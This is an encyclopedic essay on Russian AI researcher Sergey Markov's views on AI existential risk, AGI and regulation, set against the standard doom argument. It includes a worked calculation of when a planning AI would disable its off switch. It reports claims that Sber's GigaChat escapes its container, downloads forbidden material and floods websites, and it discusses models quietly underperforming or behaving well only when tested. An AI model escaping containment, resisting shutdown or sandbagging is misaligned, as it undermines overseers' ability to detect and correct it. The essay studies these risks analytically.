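# Sergey Markov's Russian lectures and interviews on AI existential risk

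## Who Sergey Markov is and where he has spoken about AI risk

Sergey Markov (Сергей Марков) is a Russian computer scientist who runs a machine-learning research department at Sberbank (Sber), a large state-controlled bank. He wrote the chess engine SmarThink, worked on some of the first large Russian generative models, and wrote *Охота на электроовец* (2023), a long history of artificial intelligence in Russian. Some researchers hold that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Markov's position on this is not easy to document.

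Computer-chess sites usually spell his name Sergei Markoff. He shares his name with a Russian political scientist born in 1958, who is usually the "Sergei Markov" quoted on world affairs.

### From chess to generative models

Markov was posting about his chess engine, SmarThink, on computer-chess forums by September 2002. Such an engine looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. The number of sequences grows rapidly with depth, so much of the work in writing an engine is deciding which ones it should search further. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SmarThink*, Markov put a lot of chess knowledge into the program to guide its search, and it plays aggressively. Some of his methods drew on the work of Mikhail Botvinnik, the Soviet world champion who later worked on computer chess, particularly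 his idea of analysing the trajectories along which pieces can reach their targets.

Markov's best-known technical contribution came out of that work. An engine that searches only a fixed number of moves ahead can misjudge a position in which it is about to lose a piece. It finds a few pointless moves that delay the loss until after the search ends, and so scores the position as safe. Programmers call this the horizon problem. In October 2003 Markov proposed a "same threat extension", in which the engine searches a line more deeply if the opponent's threat is still there after the defender has moved, because the defender has probably only postponed it. Other programmers came to call this the Botvinnik-Markoff extension, the name used in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Sergei Markoff*.

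SmarThink won the Russian computer chess championship in 2004 and the championship of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, in 2005. It came third in the Commonwealth championship in 2008, behind the engines WildCat and Strelka. Markov kept developing it for another decade. Version 1.98 came out in January 2018, after what the wiki describes as massive automated tuning, in which a computer adjusts values in the program that the programmer would otherwise set by hand.

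At Sber he moved to systems that learn far more of their behaviour from data. Serokell's *How Sber Built ruDALL-E*, an interview from late 2021, introduces him as chief of the experimental machine learning systems department at SberDevices, the group's devices business. The interview also covers ruGPT-3, a Russian counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. It is a large language model, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Markov said that "quite the same team" had built ruGPT-3 and the later ruDALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions. He also credited researchers at Sber AI, SberCloud, Samara University and the AI Research Institute.

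In the interview Markov explained how ruDALL-E works. The model breaks the user's text into at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then generates a coarse 32-by-32 grid line by line. Another component turns the grid into a 256-by-256-pixel image. The model repeats this several times with different settings. A separate model, ruCLIP, picks the image that best fits the text, and a final network enlarges that image to 1,024 pixels a side.

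The team collected 120 million image-text pairs and trained two versions, with 1.3 billion and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Training took 24,256 GPU-days, or about 66 years on a single graphics processor. Markov called it the greatest computational project in Russia at the time. Those figures are small by 2026 standards, but Markov has trained large models himself.

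He also spoke frankly about the model's failures. The team tracked its progress with test prompts, of which cats were the most telling. An early image of a cat with a red ribbon had three ears. When prompted for lettering, the model produced quasi-letters that had little to do with the request, and the team named the result the "dallean" language.

Sber released the code and the trained models under an open licence. Markov argued that open source is essential to science because outsiders reproduce results, find bugs and vulnerabilities, and fix them. His example was a contributor whose code had made the image generator up to ten times faster that October. His argument was about how research should work, and it is weak evidence of his views on regulation.

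### His present post

Sberbank's *Machine Learning R&D Department* page names Markov as the department's managing director. It lists the department's fields as language processing, computer vision, speech synthesis, augmented reality, generative art and AI systems that combine several kinds of data. The page is undated except for a copyright line running to 2026.

That matters because Sber reorganised in the meantime. On 30 October 2025, Interfax's *Sberbank creating unit for developing generative AI* (2025) reported a new unit for generative AI under Anton Frolov, previously chief technology officer of the internet company VK. Frolov's brief was the underlying platforms and models, which overlaps heavily with the work of Markov's department. Neither the bank's page nor the Interfax report explains how the two units fit together, so it is safest to describe Markov as head of machine-learning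 research and development at Sber, not head of Sber's AI as a whole.

### The book and the public appearances

*Охота на электроовец* translates roughly as "The Hunt for Electric Sheep", a nod to Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* The book is a history of the whole field, which makes it a natural place to discuss where the field is going and what could go wrong, but one would have to read it to find out which chapters do so and what Markov concludes.

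Serokell interviewed Markov about ruDALL-E, and most of the questions were about engineering, open source and commercial use. The closest the interviewer came to AI risk was asking how large a role ethics played in SberDevices' research, and whether image models trained on the open internet might cause problems. Markov replied that such a model is a piece of technology, not a finished product, and that it carries whatever prejudices were in its data. He said his team already ran ethical tests as standard and was working on new benchmarks. Neither he nor the interviewer raised extinction, machines escaping human control or the law.

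When asked about future plans, he did make one passing remark about intelligence in general. He mentioned the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. He expected models that combine text and images to change how the public sees AI and to raise the standard for intelligence again. This may suggest some doubt about fixed tests for human-level AI, though he did not say so.

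On 5 September 2024 a speaker listed as Сергей Сергеевич Марков addressed the main scientific seminar of Innopolis University, near Kazan. The talk, Марков (2024), *Передовой край исследований в области больших языковых моделей* ("The frontier of research on large language models"), had a ninety-minute slot. He is very probably the same man, since the name, middle initial and topic all fit, though the listing gives no affiliation. The listing links to a video but has no abstract, and it is unclear from the title whether he discussed AGI or safety or only architectures.

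Neither the interview nor the seminar listing establishes what Markov thinks about existential risk, AGI or regulation. He may well have addressed all three at length in Russian, in the book or in talks. But without his own words on the question, it is guesswork to call him either a sceptic about AI doom or a believer in it.

Statements from Markov's employer, Sber, cannot substitute for his own either. Николаев (2026), in *В Сбербанке уверены, что в США преувеличивают степень выхода ИИ*, reported on 9 October 2026 that Frolov, a senior figure at Sber, had blamed American companies' publicity departments for creating the danger of AI exceeding its tasks.

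### The argument for existential risk

Any view on AI existential risk, including Markov's, has to be judged against the argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its best-known advocates include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and Nate Soares, the institute's president. The standard argument has four steps.

**AI may come to exceed human abilities.** Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess engine is neither, because it can only play chess. Russian writers often call AGI "сильный ИИ" (strong AI), but some of them use the phrase for a machine that truly understands or is conscious. The argument depends only on ability, since a system with no inner life could still plan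 better than its makers.

**An AI system's goals may differ from ours.** Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. It is difficult because developers of modern systems do not program these aims directly. They adjust a network until its behaviour scores well in training, and different aims can produce the same score. The prejudices Markov described in image models are a mild, everyday example of properties that nobody chose, although a biased picture is very different from a hostile plan.

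The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. Advocates cite it against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what is right and act on it. Because the thesis only concerns what is possible, an advocate has to argue separately, from how training works, that a real system is likely to end up with a bad goal.

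**It may resist correction.** If developers could always notice a wrong goal and fix it, the second step would be only an expensive nuisance. The worry comes from instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give a system reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Similarly, chess engines with quite different plans for checkmate all try to keep their queen, since a queen helps with nearly any plan. SmarThink had no reason to protect its power supply because it could consider only chess moves. A system that plans over the real world and knows it can be switched off could have such a reason.

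The practical disagreement is whether misbehaviour of this sort stays fixable. In the interview that Николаев reported, Frolov conceded that Sber's own model GigaChat does the sort of thing American firms publicise: it breaks out of its software container, downloads things it should not, and floods websites with requests. He considers all of this manageable and would treat it like any other software defect. An advocate of the four-step argument can agree with him about today's systems. But ordinary debugging assumes that the defect is not being concealed from the programmer, and the third step is about a system capable enough to conceal it.

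People usually learn to handle a dangerous technology by having accidents and correcting for them, but if a superintelligent system took control of the resources humans depend on, there might be no chance to correct the mistake. In ForkLog's *AI Expert Warns of Superintelligent AI Threats*, Yudkowsky argues that something very powerful and indifferent to people generally destroys them, on purpose or as a side effect, much as a builder destroys an anthill without having anything against ants.

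Advocates differ over how likely all this is, and Soares is near the top of the range: TASS's *Ex-Google, Microsoft engineer says risk of humanity's demise due to AI* quotes him as putting the chance of humanity's demise at "at least 95%". A little arithmetic shows how much confidence that takes. Suppose catastrophe comes only by this route, and call the probability of each step, given the ones before it, p₁ to p₄. The overall risk is then

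p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

To reach 95%, the four probabilities have to average almost 99%. If every step has even odds, the result is about 6%. A critic can therefore reject Soares's figure by finding real doubt at a single step, but the risk is negligible only if at least one step is close to impossible or several are quite unlikely.

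## His arguments against the claim that AI could destroy humanity

Neither the interview with Markov nor the conference pages that name him contain an argument that AI will not destroy humanity. He may well hold some of the standard sceptical views, for example that machines lack evolved drives, that fear of AI comes from science fiction, or that the real danger is people misusing it, but crediting him with any of them would be a guess.

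The available material is limited to a panel he was due to speak on, a few of his remarks about the risks of image models, and arguments from people who work near him. These relate to different steps of the argument that AI could destroy humanity (AI exceeds human abilities, has the wrong goals, resists correction, and leaves no chance to recover).

### The panel on strong AI

The best lead is a discussion called "Strong AI: risks and benefits", held on 26 October 2023 at Fall into ML, a machine-learning conference in Moscow. HSE University's *Panel discussion №1* lists "Sergey Markov, Sber" as a speaker, alongside Karen Ghazaryan of the organisation Digital Economy and two HSE researchers, Fedor Ratnikov and Anastasia Ugleva. This is almost certainly the same Markov, since the name and employer match.

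HSE University (2023) later published an account of the conference, according to which the panel discussed how to define strong AI, what it could do, and risks such as "privacy, security, and autonomy". Extinction is not on the list, although "autonomy" could refer to machines acting on their own as well as to people losing their independence. The account quotes only Ghazaryan from this panel and does not mention Markov, so the programme shows only that the organisers expected him. According to the account, video is available on the conference website, which is probably the best place to start for Markov's position in his own words.

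Ghazaryan's argument concerns the first step. He said that strong AI "remains elusive" given the state of the technology and the horizon of strategic planning. He was more worried about software errors and security failures in models that already run without human intervention, and he wanted risk-based rules for particular industries. If strong AI is beyond the planning horizon, it makes sense to focus mostly on those nearer problems.

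But preparation also takes time. If planners with a ten-year horizon start only when strong AI comes within it, and working out how to align a very capable system takes fifteen years, they will finish five years late. Ghazaryan's argument therefore holds only if the safety work is quick or work on today's systems will carry over. The argument also dates from 2023, and AI systems are far more capable now.

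### Markov's remarks on image models

Markov's remarks come closest to addressing the second step, in which systems acquire properties that nobody chose. He drew a distinction for Serokell between a model and a finished product. If harm depends mainly on the product, a developer can tolerate flaws in the underlying model and catch them before the public is exposed.

Sber had already put ruDALL-E into its Salute assistant app, where users could ask for a picture. Because the model was also openly available, an outside developer had retrained it to design sneakers. Sber could test its own app but couldn't control what outsiders built, so any ethical testing it wanted to guarantee had to happen before the release.

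Markov was talking about pictures and did not extend the point to more dangerous systems. An obvious objection to extending it is that a highly capable AI system could do damage while its developers were still testing it or using it internally, before there was any product to check.

He also said his team's recent tests had produced fairly realistic pictures of famous people in new situations, including films they had never appeared in. The examples showed Elon Musk as a cosmonaut and in *Interstellar*. This capability could clearly be misused, but Markov presented it as giving "new space for imagination" and didn't mention forgery or deception. That part of the interview was light-hearted, so the omission is weak evidence of his views. Still, nothing in the interview supports the idea that he regards human misuse as the main danger.

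### Whether a machine needs a wish to survive

A common objection to the third step is that machines did not evolve. Animals fear death because ancestors that didn't left fewer descendants. On this view, a computer program has no such history and so no reason to resist being switched off, and people who expect it to resist are treating a machine as a person. Markov doesn't take a side on this in his quoted remarks. The objection is still worth examining because instrumental convergence is supposed to lead a machine to protect itself even if it has no wish to survive.

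For example, a chess engine with the horizon problem, which Markov worked on, will make pointless moves to put off losing a piece. It chooses them by comparing scores, and the lines in which it keeps the piece score higher. A human opponent can mistake this for desperation.

Now take a system that plans in the real world and has one task. Count a finished task as worth 1 and an unfinished one as 0. Let

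- q be the chance that the system finishes if it keeps running,
- s be the chance that its operators switch it off before it finishes,
- c be the cost of disabling the off switch, including the risk of getting caught.

If the system leaves the switch alone, its expected score is (1 − s)q. If it disables the switch, its expected score is q − c. It does better by disabling the switch whenever

sq > c.

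With q = 0.9, s = 0.2 and c = 0.05, leaving the switch alone gives 0.72 and disabling it gives 0.85. The calculation has no term for fear of death or for valuing existence. The system protects itself only because it cannot finish the task once it is turned off.

So machines are not necessarily safe even if they have no evolved drives. But a sceptic can dispute the premises of the calculation.

One factor is c, what the system loses by disabling the switch. If c rises to 0.3, because people watch the system closely and would probably catch it, then disabling the switch gives only 0.6 and the system leaves it alone. This is roughly the situation of a weak system under good supervision. It is less reassuring for a very capable system, because skill at planning and computer security would tend to make c small.

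Developers could also change the system's goal. Suppose they give it a score of r whenever they switch it off. Leaving the switch alone now gives an expected score of 0.72 + 0.2r. If disabling the switch still subtracts 0.05 from its score, leaving it alone is better when r is above 0.65. But if r is above 0.9, the system scores higher by being switched off than by doing its job, and it might misbehave to get switched off. In this example, any r between 0.65 and 0.9 works.

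That range is fairly wide, but its lower end, q − c/s, rises towards q as the switch becomes easier to disable and c falls. When c is zero, the only value left is r = 0.9, and even then the system is merely indifferent between leaving the switch working and breaking it. The approach therefore leaves the most room for error with systems that could not easily disable the switch anyway. The developers would also need to know q, which differs from task to task.

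I think the sceptic's better reply is about how real systems work. Training gives a large language model many tendencies rather than an explicit calculation like this one, and developers can train it to accept being stopped. Testing is needed to find out how closely its behaviour resembles that of the planner in the example. The model's lack of evolved drives does not settle the question either, because it learns from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive, and it could pick up the behaviour from them.

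### Whether developers can fix what goes wrong

Frolov's argument that bad behaviour is manageable is his own, not Markov's, and its two parts are hard to reconcile. In the interview that Nikolaev reported, Frolov said companies have a publicity motive, because they look good when they say a model was clever enough to fool its creators. But he also conceded that Sber's GigaChat misbehaves in the same ways.

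Companies have a motive to dramatise these episodes. But if GigaChat also breaks out of its software container, American publicity departments cannot have invented the behaviour and can at most have exaggerated how much it matters. His argument then depends on his other claim, that developers can treat these episodes like ordinary bugs.

Denis Turdakov, who heads a centre for trusted AI at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute for System Programming, gave a reason for doubt at the 2023 conference, though in a different session and not in reply to Frolov. According to HSE University, he said that machine learning theory was in its infancy and that developers of self-driving cars, for example, cannot guarantee that the algorithm won't fail in some very unlikely situation that nobody considered during training. Programmers can often trace an ordinary bug to particular lines of code and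 correct them, but developers may remove the failures they have seen in a trained network and still not know which ones remain.

Developers could test Frolov's claim by running successive versions of a model in a deliberately weakened container and counting how often each version breaks out. A steep fall in breakouts from one version to the next would support his claim. The support would be weaker if the newer model could also recognise a test, since it might then behave well only while the developers were watching.

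Quiet misbehaviour would be harder to reconcile with the bug-fixing view. A model that floods a website with requests leaves obvious traces. If a model instead did worse work on certain tasks without saying so, its developers would see only a poor result, which looks much like a genuine failure. They could still detect it by setting equally hard tasks under different descriptions and comparing the scores, but only if they already suspected something.

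A case like that would be evidence against the premise that developers will notice what needs fixing. It would be much weaker evidence of a drive to survive, because a model could hold back for reasons unrelated to protecting itself.

It would also be little evidence for the last step of the argument, because a model that secretly does poor work is a long way from one that could take over the resources people depend on. But it would weaken the assurance that developers would see plenty of warnings first.

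### Danger from AI that does what it is told

Even if Markov fully answered the self-preservation argument, part of the case for extinction would remain. In *will ai actually destroy humanity* (2026), Liron Shapira, host of the *Doom Debates* series, bases that case on three claims: that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first such systems, and that the outcome is lethal even if they succeed. He was defending these claims against a series of challengers in Berkeley in June 2026, not responding to Markov.

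The third claim is unusual because Shapira's argument, unlike the four-step argument, does not require an AI system with the wrong goals. His notes link to the economist Robin Hanson's idea of a "dream time", a period of slack before resources become scarce. This suggests he worries that competition between AI systems could leave less and less for humans, even if each system faithfully served its owner.

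Some made-up numbers show what this does to a sceptic's task. Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives, a 50% chance that it is then misaligned, and a 20% chance that the outcome is lethal even if it is aligned. Suppose also that misaligned superintelligence is always fatal. The total risk is

0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.48.

A perfect argument that superintelligence will never be misaligned would reduce this to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. That is a large reduction, but a 16% risk of extinction is still enormous. To get it much lower, the sceptic would have to show that superintelligence is unlikely or that people could keep competition between such systems from turning lethal. The fact that machines have no evolved wish to dominate would not establish the second point, since their owners' ambitions would be enough to drive the competition.

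## His views on AGI and regulation, and the Russian response

Markov's 2021 interview left open whether he was a sceptic about AI doom, but he made his scepticism clear in a later one. In December 2025 the Belarusian science magazine *Наука и инновации* ("Science and Innovation") published his interview with Zhanna Komarova, *Эпоха разумных систем* ("The age of intelligent systems"). He said he regards popular fears about AI, such as the plot of *The Terminator*, with great irony. He also dismissed the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves and quickly become a superintelligence outside human control, as unrealizable and a "slightly unscientific fiction". But he added that people shouldn't treat such forecasts lightly or let things drift.

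### What he expects of AI

In the interview, Markov did not define AGI, predict when it would arrive or say how likely it was. Komarova came close to asking about this when she asked whether the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, was the last design needed to reach AGI and only had to be scaled up. He talked about the transformer but did not address AGI.

His main complaint was how much computation self-attention requires. This part of a transformer compares each token in a text with the others. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times the computation in that part. Researchers have tried comparing fewer pairs, and they have tried recurrent designs such as Mamba and RWKV, which update a running summary as they process the text. Markov said that none of these had yet shown a radical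 advantage over transformers across a wide range of tasks. He thought the field might abandon transformers within five years but would not predict it.

His clearest dated forecast was about robots. Asked which area AI would transform most in the next three to five years (the end of 2028 to the end of 2030), he chose robotics, because new models combine language, vision and physical action in one network. He said developers could now see a path to truly universal robots for the first time. More tentatively, he said that fundamentally different computing devices might replace classical electronics in 10 to 20 years (about 2035 to 2045). It is too early to judge either forecast.

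He was also sceptical of the exponential curves people like to draw. A rising parameter count means little, he said, without enough training time and data. A formula that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022 makes the same point. They modelled a language model's average prediction error as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. If D stays fixed, even an infinitely large network keeps the error B/D^β. More data shrinks that term slowly: with their estimate of β, about 0.28, ten times the text cuts it roughly in half.

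Markov expected the returns from simply adding data and computing power to fall, but he did not expect progress to stop. He listed several ways to get more out of the same data, including synthetic data, training on examples in a better order, and systems of cooperating agents. He thought a market correction was likely but ruled out a new "AI winter", a period when interest and funding collapse, because AI is already part of too many everyday products.

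### The intelligence explosion

Markov said there were objective reasons why an intelligence explosion could not happen, but he didn't set them out as an argument. He said this at the end of his answer about limits on scaling, so those limits are presumably among the reasons.

Some of these limits come from physics. Under Landauer's principle, for example, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how many steps per second a computer can take with a given amount of energy. Markov is right that these laws rule out unlimited intelligence. But he also pointed out that the human brain runs on only 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains, so physics allows a single building to do far more computation than one human mind. An upper limit on intelligence is reassuring only if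 it is near the human level, and these laws don't imply that it is.

The engineering limits are a better basis for his view. He noted that energy supply cannot grow as fast as the computing budgets for training large models, and that digitised data grows more slowly than computing power. Suppose AI takes over all the thinking in AI research, but 40% of research time is spent waiting for experiments that need scarce chips. Even infinitely fast thinking would then speed up research by a factor of only 1/0.4 = 2.5. This would be a one-off gain rather than an explosion, although it would still leave much less time to find and fix problems. The weakness of this argument is that better ideas could also reduce the number of experiments researchers need, and Markov expects methods to become more efficient.

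His forecast of continued progress has held up so far. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, tracks a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes on half its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on software tasks, against about one hour in March 2025. The newer tasks are harder, so the two numbers are not perfectly comparable, but the growth is very large.

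The same result gives less support to his claim about explosions. An explosion in the relevant sense requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, so steady doubling does not qualify. At METR's current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, three years would bring ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many would fit into 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 months, and physical limits would eventually have to break the pattern.

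In March 2025 METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months, so it has roughly halved since then. More spending and better training methods could explain this without AI having sped up its own development. Still, "unrealizable" looks too strong, because the data are compatible with Markov's view but are also what one would expect early on if he were wrong.

### Slowing AI down

Markov thinks that deliberately slowing AI would itself be dangerous. He told Komarova that in the nineteenth century, someone who wanted to wipe out humanity had no suitable tools, and even blowing up all the world's gunpowder would hardly have done it. Nuclear weapons and biotechnology changed that. He argues that people's ability to manage such power grows much more slowly than the power itself, because biological evolution is slow and social institutions can only do so much without better technology. In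 his view, AI helps people against these threats because it extends human intelligence. Holding it back would be a "collective lobotomy" that left humanity intellectually disarmed in many catastrophic scenarios. He also compared stopping technological progress to braking sharply at huge speed.

This is a serious argument, and he is right that risk analysis should cover the risks of delay. But a lobotomy removes abilities the patient already has, whereas a pause in training more powerful models would leave existing models in use, and society would lose only what the next models would have added.

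It's possible to write down when a delay is worth it. Let b be the chance, per year of delay, of a catastrophe that better AI would have prevented. Let d be the amount by which a year of extra safety work lowers the chance that AI itself causes one. The delay reduces total risk when

d > b.

Suppose b is 0.1 percentage points. If a year's work would lower the risk from AI from 5% to 4.5%, then d is 0.5 points and the delay is well worth it. If the risk from AI was only 0.05%, even eliminating it would not justify the delay. So the lobotomy argument depends on Markov's other claim, that AI is very unlikely to escape control. Someone who doubts that claim can accept everything he says about nuclear weapons and biotechnology and still want a pause.

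His nuclear example also supports the case for strict AI regulation. He credited a complex system of checks, controls and safety rules with making nuclear catastrophe less likely. Advocates of strict regulation want a similar system for AI, though AI is easier to copy than a bomb.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the best-known call for a pause, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Markov did not mention the letter in his 2025 interview, so it would be a mistake to present his remarks as a reply to it. His reasoning does count against the proposal, but it is a weaker argument against a six-month pause than against an open-ended one.

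### What the law should do

Markov is not against all rules. The risks he takes seriously involve automated systems making errors that people can't challenge, and he gave Komarova two real cases. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, found that face-recognition systems worked well on light-skinned faces but considerably worse on dark-skinned ones, and worse on women than on men. If an airport or a bank relied on such a system, a large group of people would repeatedly run into obstacles. In the other, a faulty computer system at the British Post Office reported cash shortages that did not exist. Staff had to cover them out of their own income, some went to prison, and there was at least one suicide. The Post Office resisted calls for an audit for years.

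He compared the effect of a wrongful automated decision to that of a court verdict, except that in court a person can see the evidence and get a lawyer. He suggested transparent algorithms, checks on data and a system of appeals, as well as criteria that would make errors impossible in any use of AI. No developer of a large neural network could meet that last standard, so if he meant it literally, he was asking for more than the laws he criticises require.

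Markov opposes a single law for all of AI. Komarova had compared AI to matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in neural networks, in a question to him. He replied that a "law for regulating matrix multiplication" would sound absurd, though he conceded that the analogy was imprecise. AI has many uses, each with its own risks, so he prefers the American approach of standards for particular fields plus separate state laws.

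Markov was scathing about the European Union's AI Act. He said that experts call its effect on developers catastrophic, and that large language models would never appear if their makers obeyed all of it. He also said that Europe makes special exceptions for firms such as the French developer Mistral and uses the law mainly against foreign companies. His employer, Sber, develops language models and has an interest in light regulation, which is a good reason to check his claims.

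The strongest of them doesn't hold up well. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and both Mistral and its American competitors have kept releasing models in Europe, though they may comply only loosely. The written exemptions are for open-source models in general and do not name Mistral. Many of the Act's heaviest duties apply to listed uses, including credit scoring and biometric identification, which are close to Markov's own examples, so the Act isn't much like a law on matrix multiplication.

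The main argument against his field-by-field approach is that a general-purpose model does not belong to any one field. A hospital regulator can test a diagnostic tool, but no field's regulator is responsible for checking whether the underlying model can break into computer networks or conceal what it is doing. If the danger comes from the model's abilities, someone has to examine the model itself.

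Markov also praised China for avoiding a single law, and said its rules contain almost no penalties apart from blocking a service that fails to correct violations. This understates the rules, because China's 2023 measures on generative AI refer to penalties in its cybersecurity, data-security and privacy laws, and require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion.

The fourth approach he described is Russia's, which relies heavily on self-regulation. His example was the AI Alliance, an association of companies and academic institutions whose members promise to follow shared standards. He suggested that the state could accredit such bodies, which might eventually issue licences for uses that need stricter control. But Sber is a founding member of the Alliance, so developers would in effect be licensing one another. How strict the licensing was would depend largely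 on whether the state was willing to withdraw accreditation from a lenient body.

The Alliance helped write Russia's code of ethics for AI, which Sber and other large companies signed in October 2021. The code is voluntary and covers only civilian uses. Most of it concerns ordinary matters such as discrimination, safety and responsibility, but one clause deals with recursive self-improvement. It recommends that developers cooperate to identify ways of creating "strong" AI and prevent the threats it might bring, and that the state control the use of such AI. The Alliance, Markov's favourite example of self-regulation, has therefore endorsed a precaution against something very like the scenario he calls unrealizable. This is not a contradiction, since even an unlikely event can justify precautions that take little effort, and it fits his remark that people should not treat such forecasts lightly.

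In 2021 Markov defended the open publication of models as essential to science, but he did not return to the subject in 2025. Open publication is hard to reconcile with licensing, because a state can license a hospital that uses a downloaded model but cannot recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

His comparison with tools has a similar problem. He asked Komarova to imagine a world in which the makers of Photoshop had to prevent every illegal or offensive picture. The program would never have appeared, he said, and people can draw offensive pictures with a pencil anyway. The comparison works fairly well for image generators, but less well for the newer AI agents he had described earlier in the interview, which, unlike a pencil, plan over many steps, call on outside software and carry out actions to reach a goal. Markov would probably reply that people will still set the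 tasks and supervise the work, as he said of robots in factories. The disagreement is about whether people will be able to supervise systems much more capable than today's.

### Gref and Vedyakhin

Sber's leaders talk about AI in grander terms. Herman Gref, the bank's chief executive, told young people at a festival in March 2024 that "we grossly underestimated artificial intelligence" (World Youth Festival, *We grossly underestimated artificial intelligence*, 2024). By September 2026 he expected developers to declare the next models AGI, according to the regional news site *В городе N*, citing TASS. He was predicting what companies will call their products, which is compatible with almost any view of what the products can do.

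Gref said in the same speech that there would be no "monster" that replaces the human mind. He thought the harder problem would be combining people with AI so that a person could use all its abilities naturally in complex thinking, and he expected that breakthrough between the 2030s and the 2040s. Markov also describes AI as a way to extend human intelligence, but he gives no date.

At about the same time, Gref said that AI agents had become more accurate over the past year but that it was too early to trust them with complex tasks, the news agency Prime reported. His caution is consistent with 27-hour time horizons, because a model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. Under the simplifying assumption that it is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes, and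 a bank has good reason to care about that shorter limit. Gref also acknowledged the pace of change, saying in November that AI had made progress in 2026 not seen in the previous three years, according to РИА Новости's *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году* (2026).

Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's first deputy, is more interested in national power. He told Reuters journalists Fabrichnaya and Bryanski that AI is "like a nuclear project" and that countries with their own large language models are forming a new "nuclear club". In a 2026 remark transcribed on the quotation site CEOInterviews (*Herman Gref on AI military applications*), Gref likened the present to the time of the Manhattan Project, but he did so to warn against letting anyone gain a decisive military lead through AI.

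All three men have compared AI with nuclear technology or discussed the two together, but none of them was warning about machines escaping control. Markov argued that AI can help people manage dangerous technologies, while his superiors described AI itself as a source of power. If they are right about the scale of that power, the comparison with matrix multiplication becomes harder to defend, because governments do not leave nuclear technology to voluntary standards.

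Vedyakhin's remarks on everyday AI are closer to Markov's concerns. He spoke of "controlled autonomy" in Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026), published when the Russian AI Center was showing a platform where different companies' AI agents negotiate directly. In December 2026 he discussed with the newspaper *Kommersant* who should be responsible for a mistake when an agent places an order. Markov's proposed appeals system addresses a similar problem from the perspective of the person harmed.

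### The Russian response

Responses to Markov himself are hard to find, including reviews of *Охота на электроовец*, any prizes it has won, and replies to the 2025 interview. Some may well exist, since a large popular history by a well-known specialist would normally attract reviews. The general Russian debate is much easier to document, but it is not a judgment on his arguments.

The clearest opposing position in Russian predates his book. In 2013 Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophes, and the life-extension campaigner Mikhail Batin published *Футурология. XXI век: бессмертие или глобальная катастрофа* ("Futurology. The 21st century: immortality or global catastrophe"). They took seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI could end humanity, while also hoping that technology would let people live far longer. So they share Markov's belief that technology can bring enormous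 benefits, and his worry that humanity's power is outgrowing its control. They disagree with him about AI, which he sees mainly as part of the solution.

Other Russian-speaking writers hold views closer to Markov's. Tulinov's *Fear of the Stochastic Parrot*, a column in the online publication T-invariant, argued that it makes no sense to stop training ChatGPT and similar models. A philosophy seminar at HSE University with the researcher Aleksandr Khomyakov reached a conclusion much like Markov's view of the real risks. According to the university's *Why Badly Trained AI Is a Bigger Threat Than a Robot Uprising*, the more immediate dangers are badly trained AI in important fields and attempts to use AI to control people's lives. But the seminar explicitly limited its reassurance about an uprising to "the present level of AI development", so it has to be argued again as systems improve, whereas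 Markov's is meant to hold for any future system.

Economists have their own version of the intelligence explosion, in which AI makes economic growth accelerate without limit. Rostislav Kapeliushnikov wrote a 67-page HSE preprint on this "singularity" in 2025. Vitaly Sergeev, a corresponding member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, said in an interview published in January 2026 that people use "artificial intelligence" for anything from factory automation to machine learning, and that this ambiguity feeds both huge expectations and serious risks.
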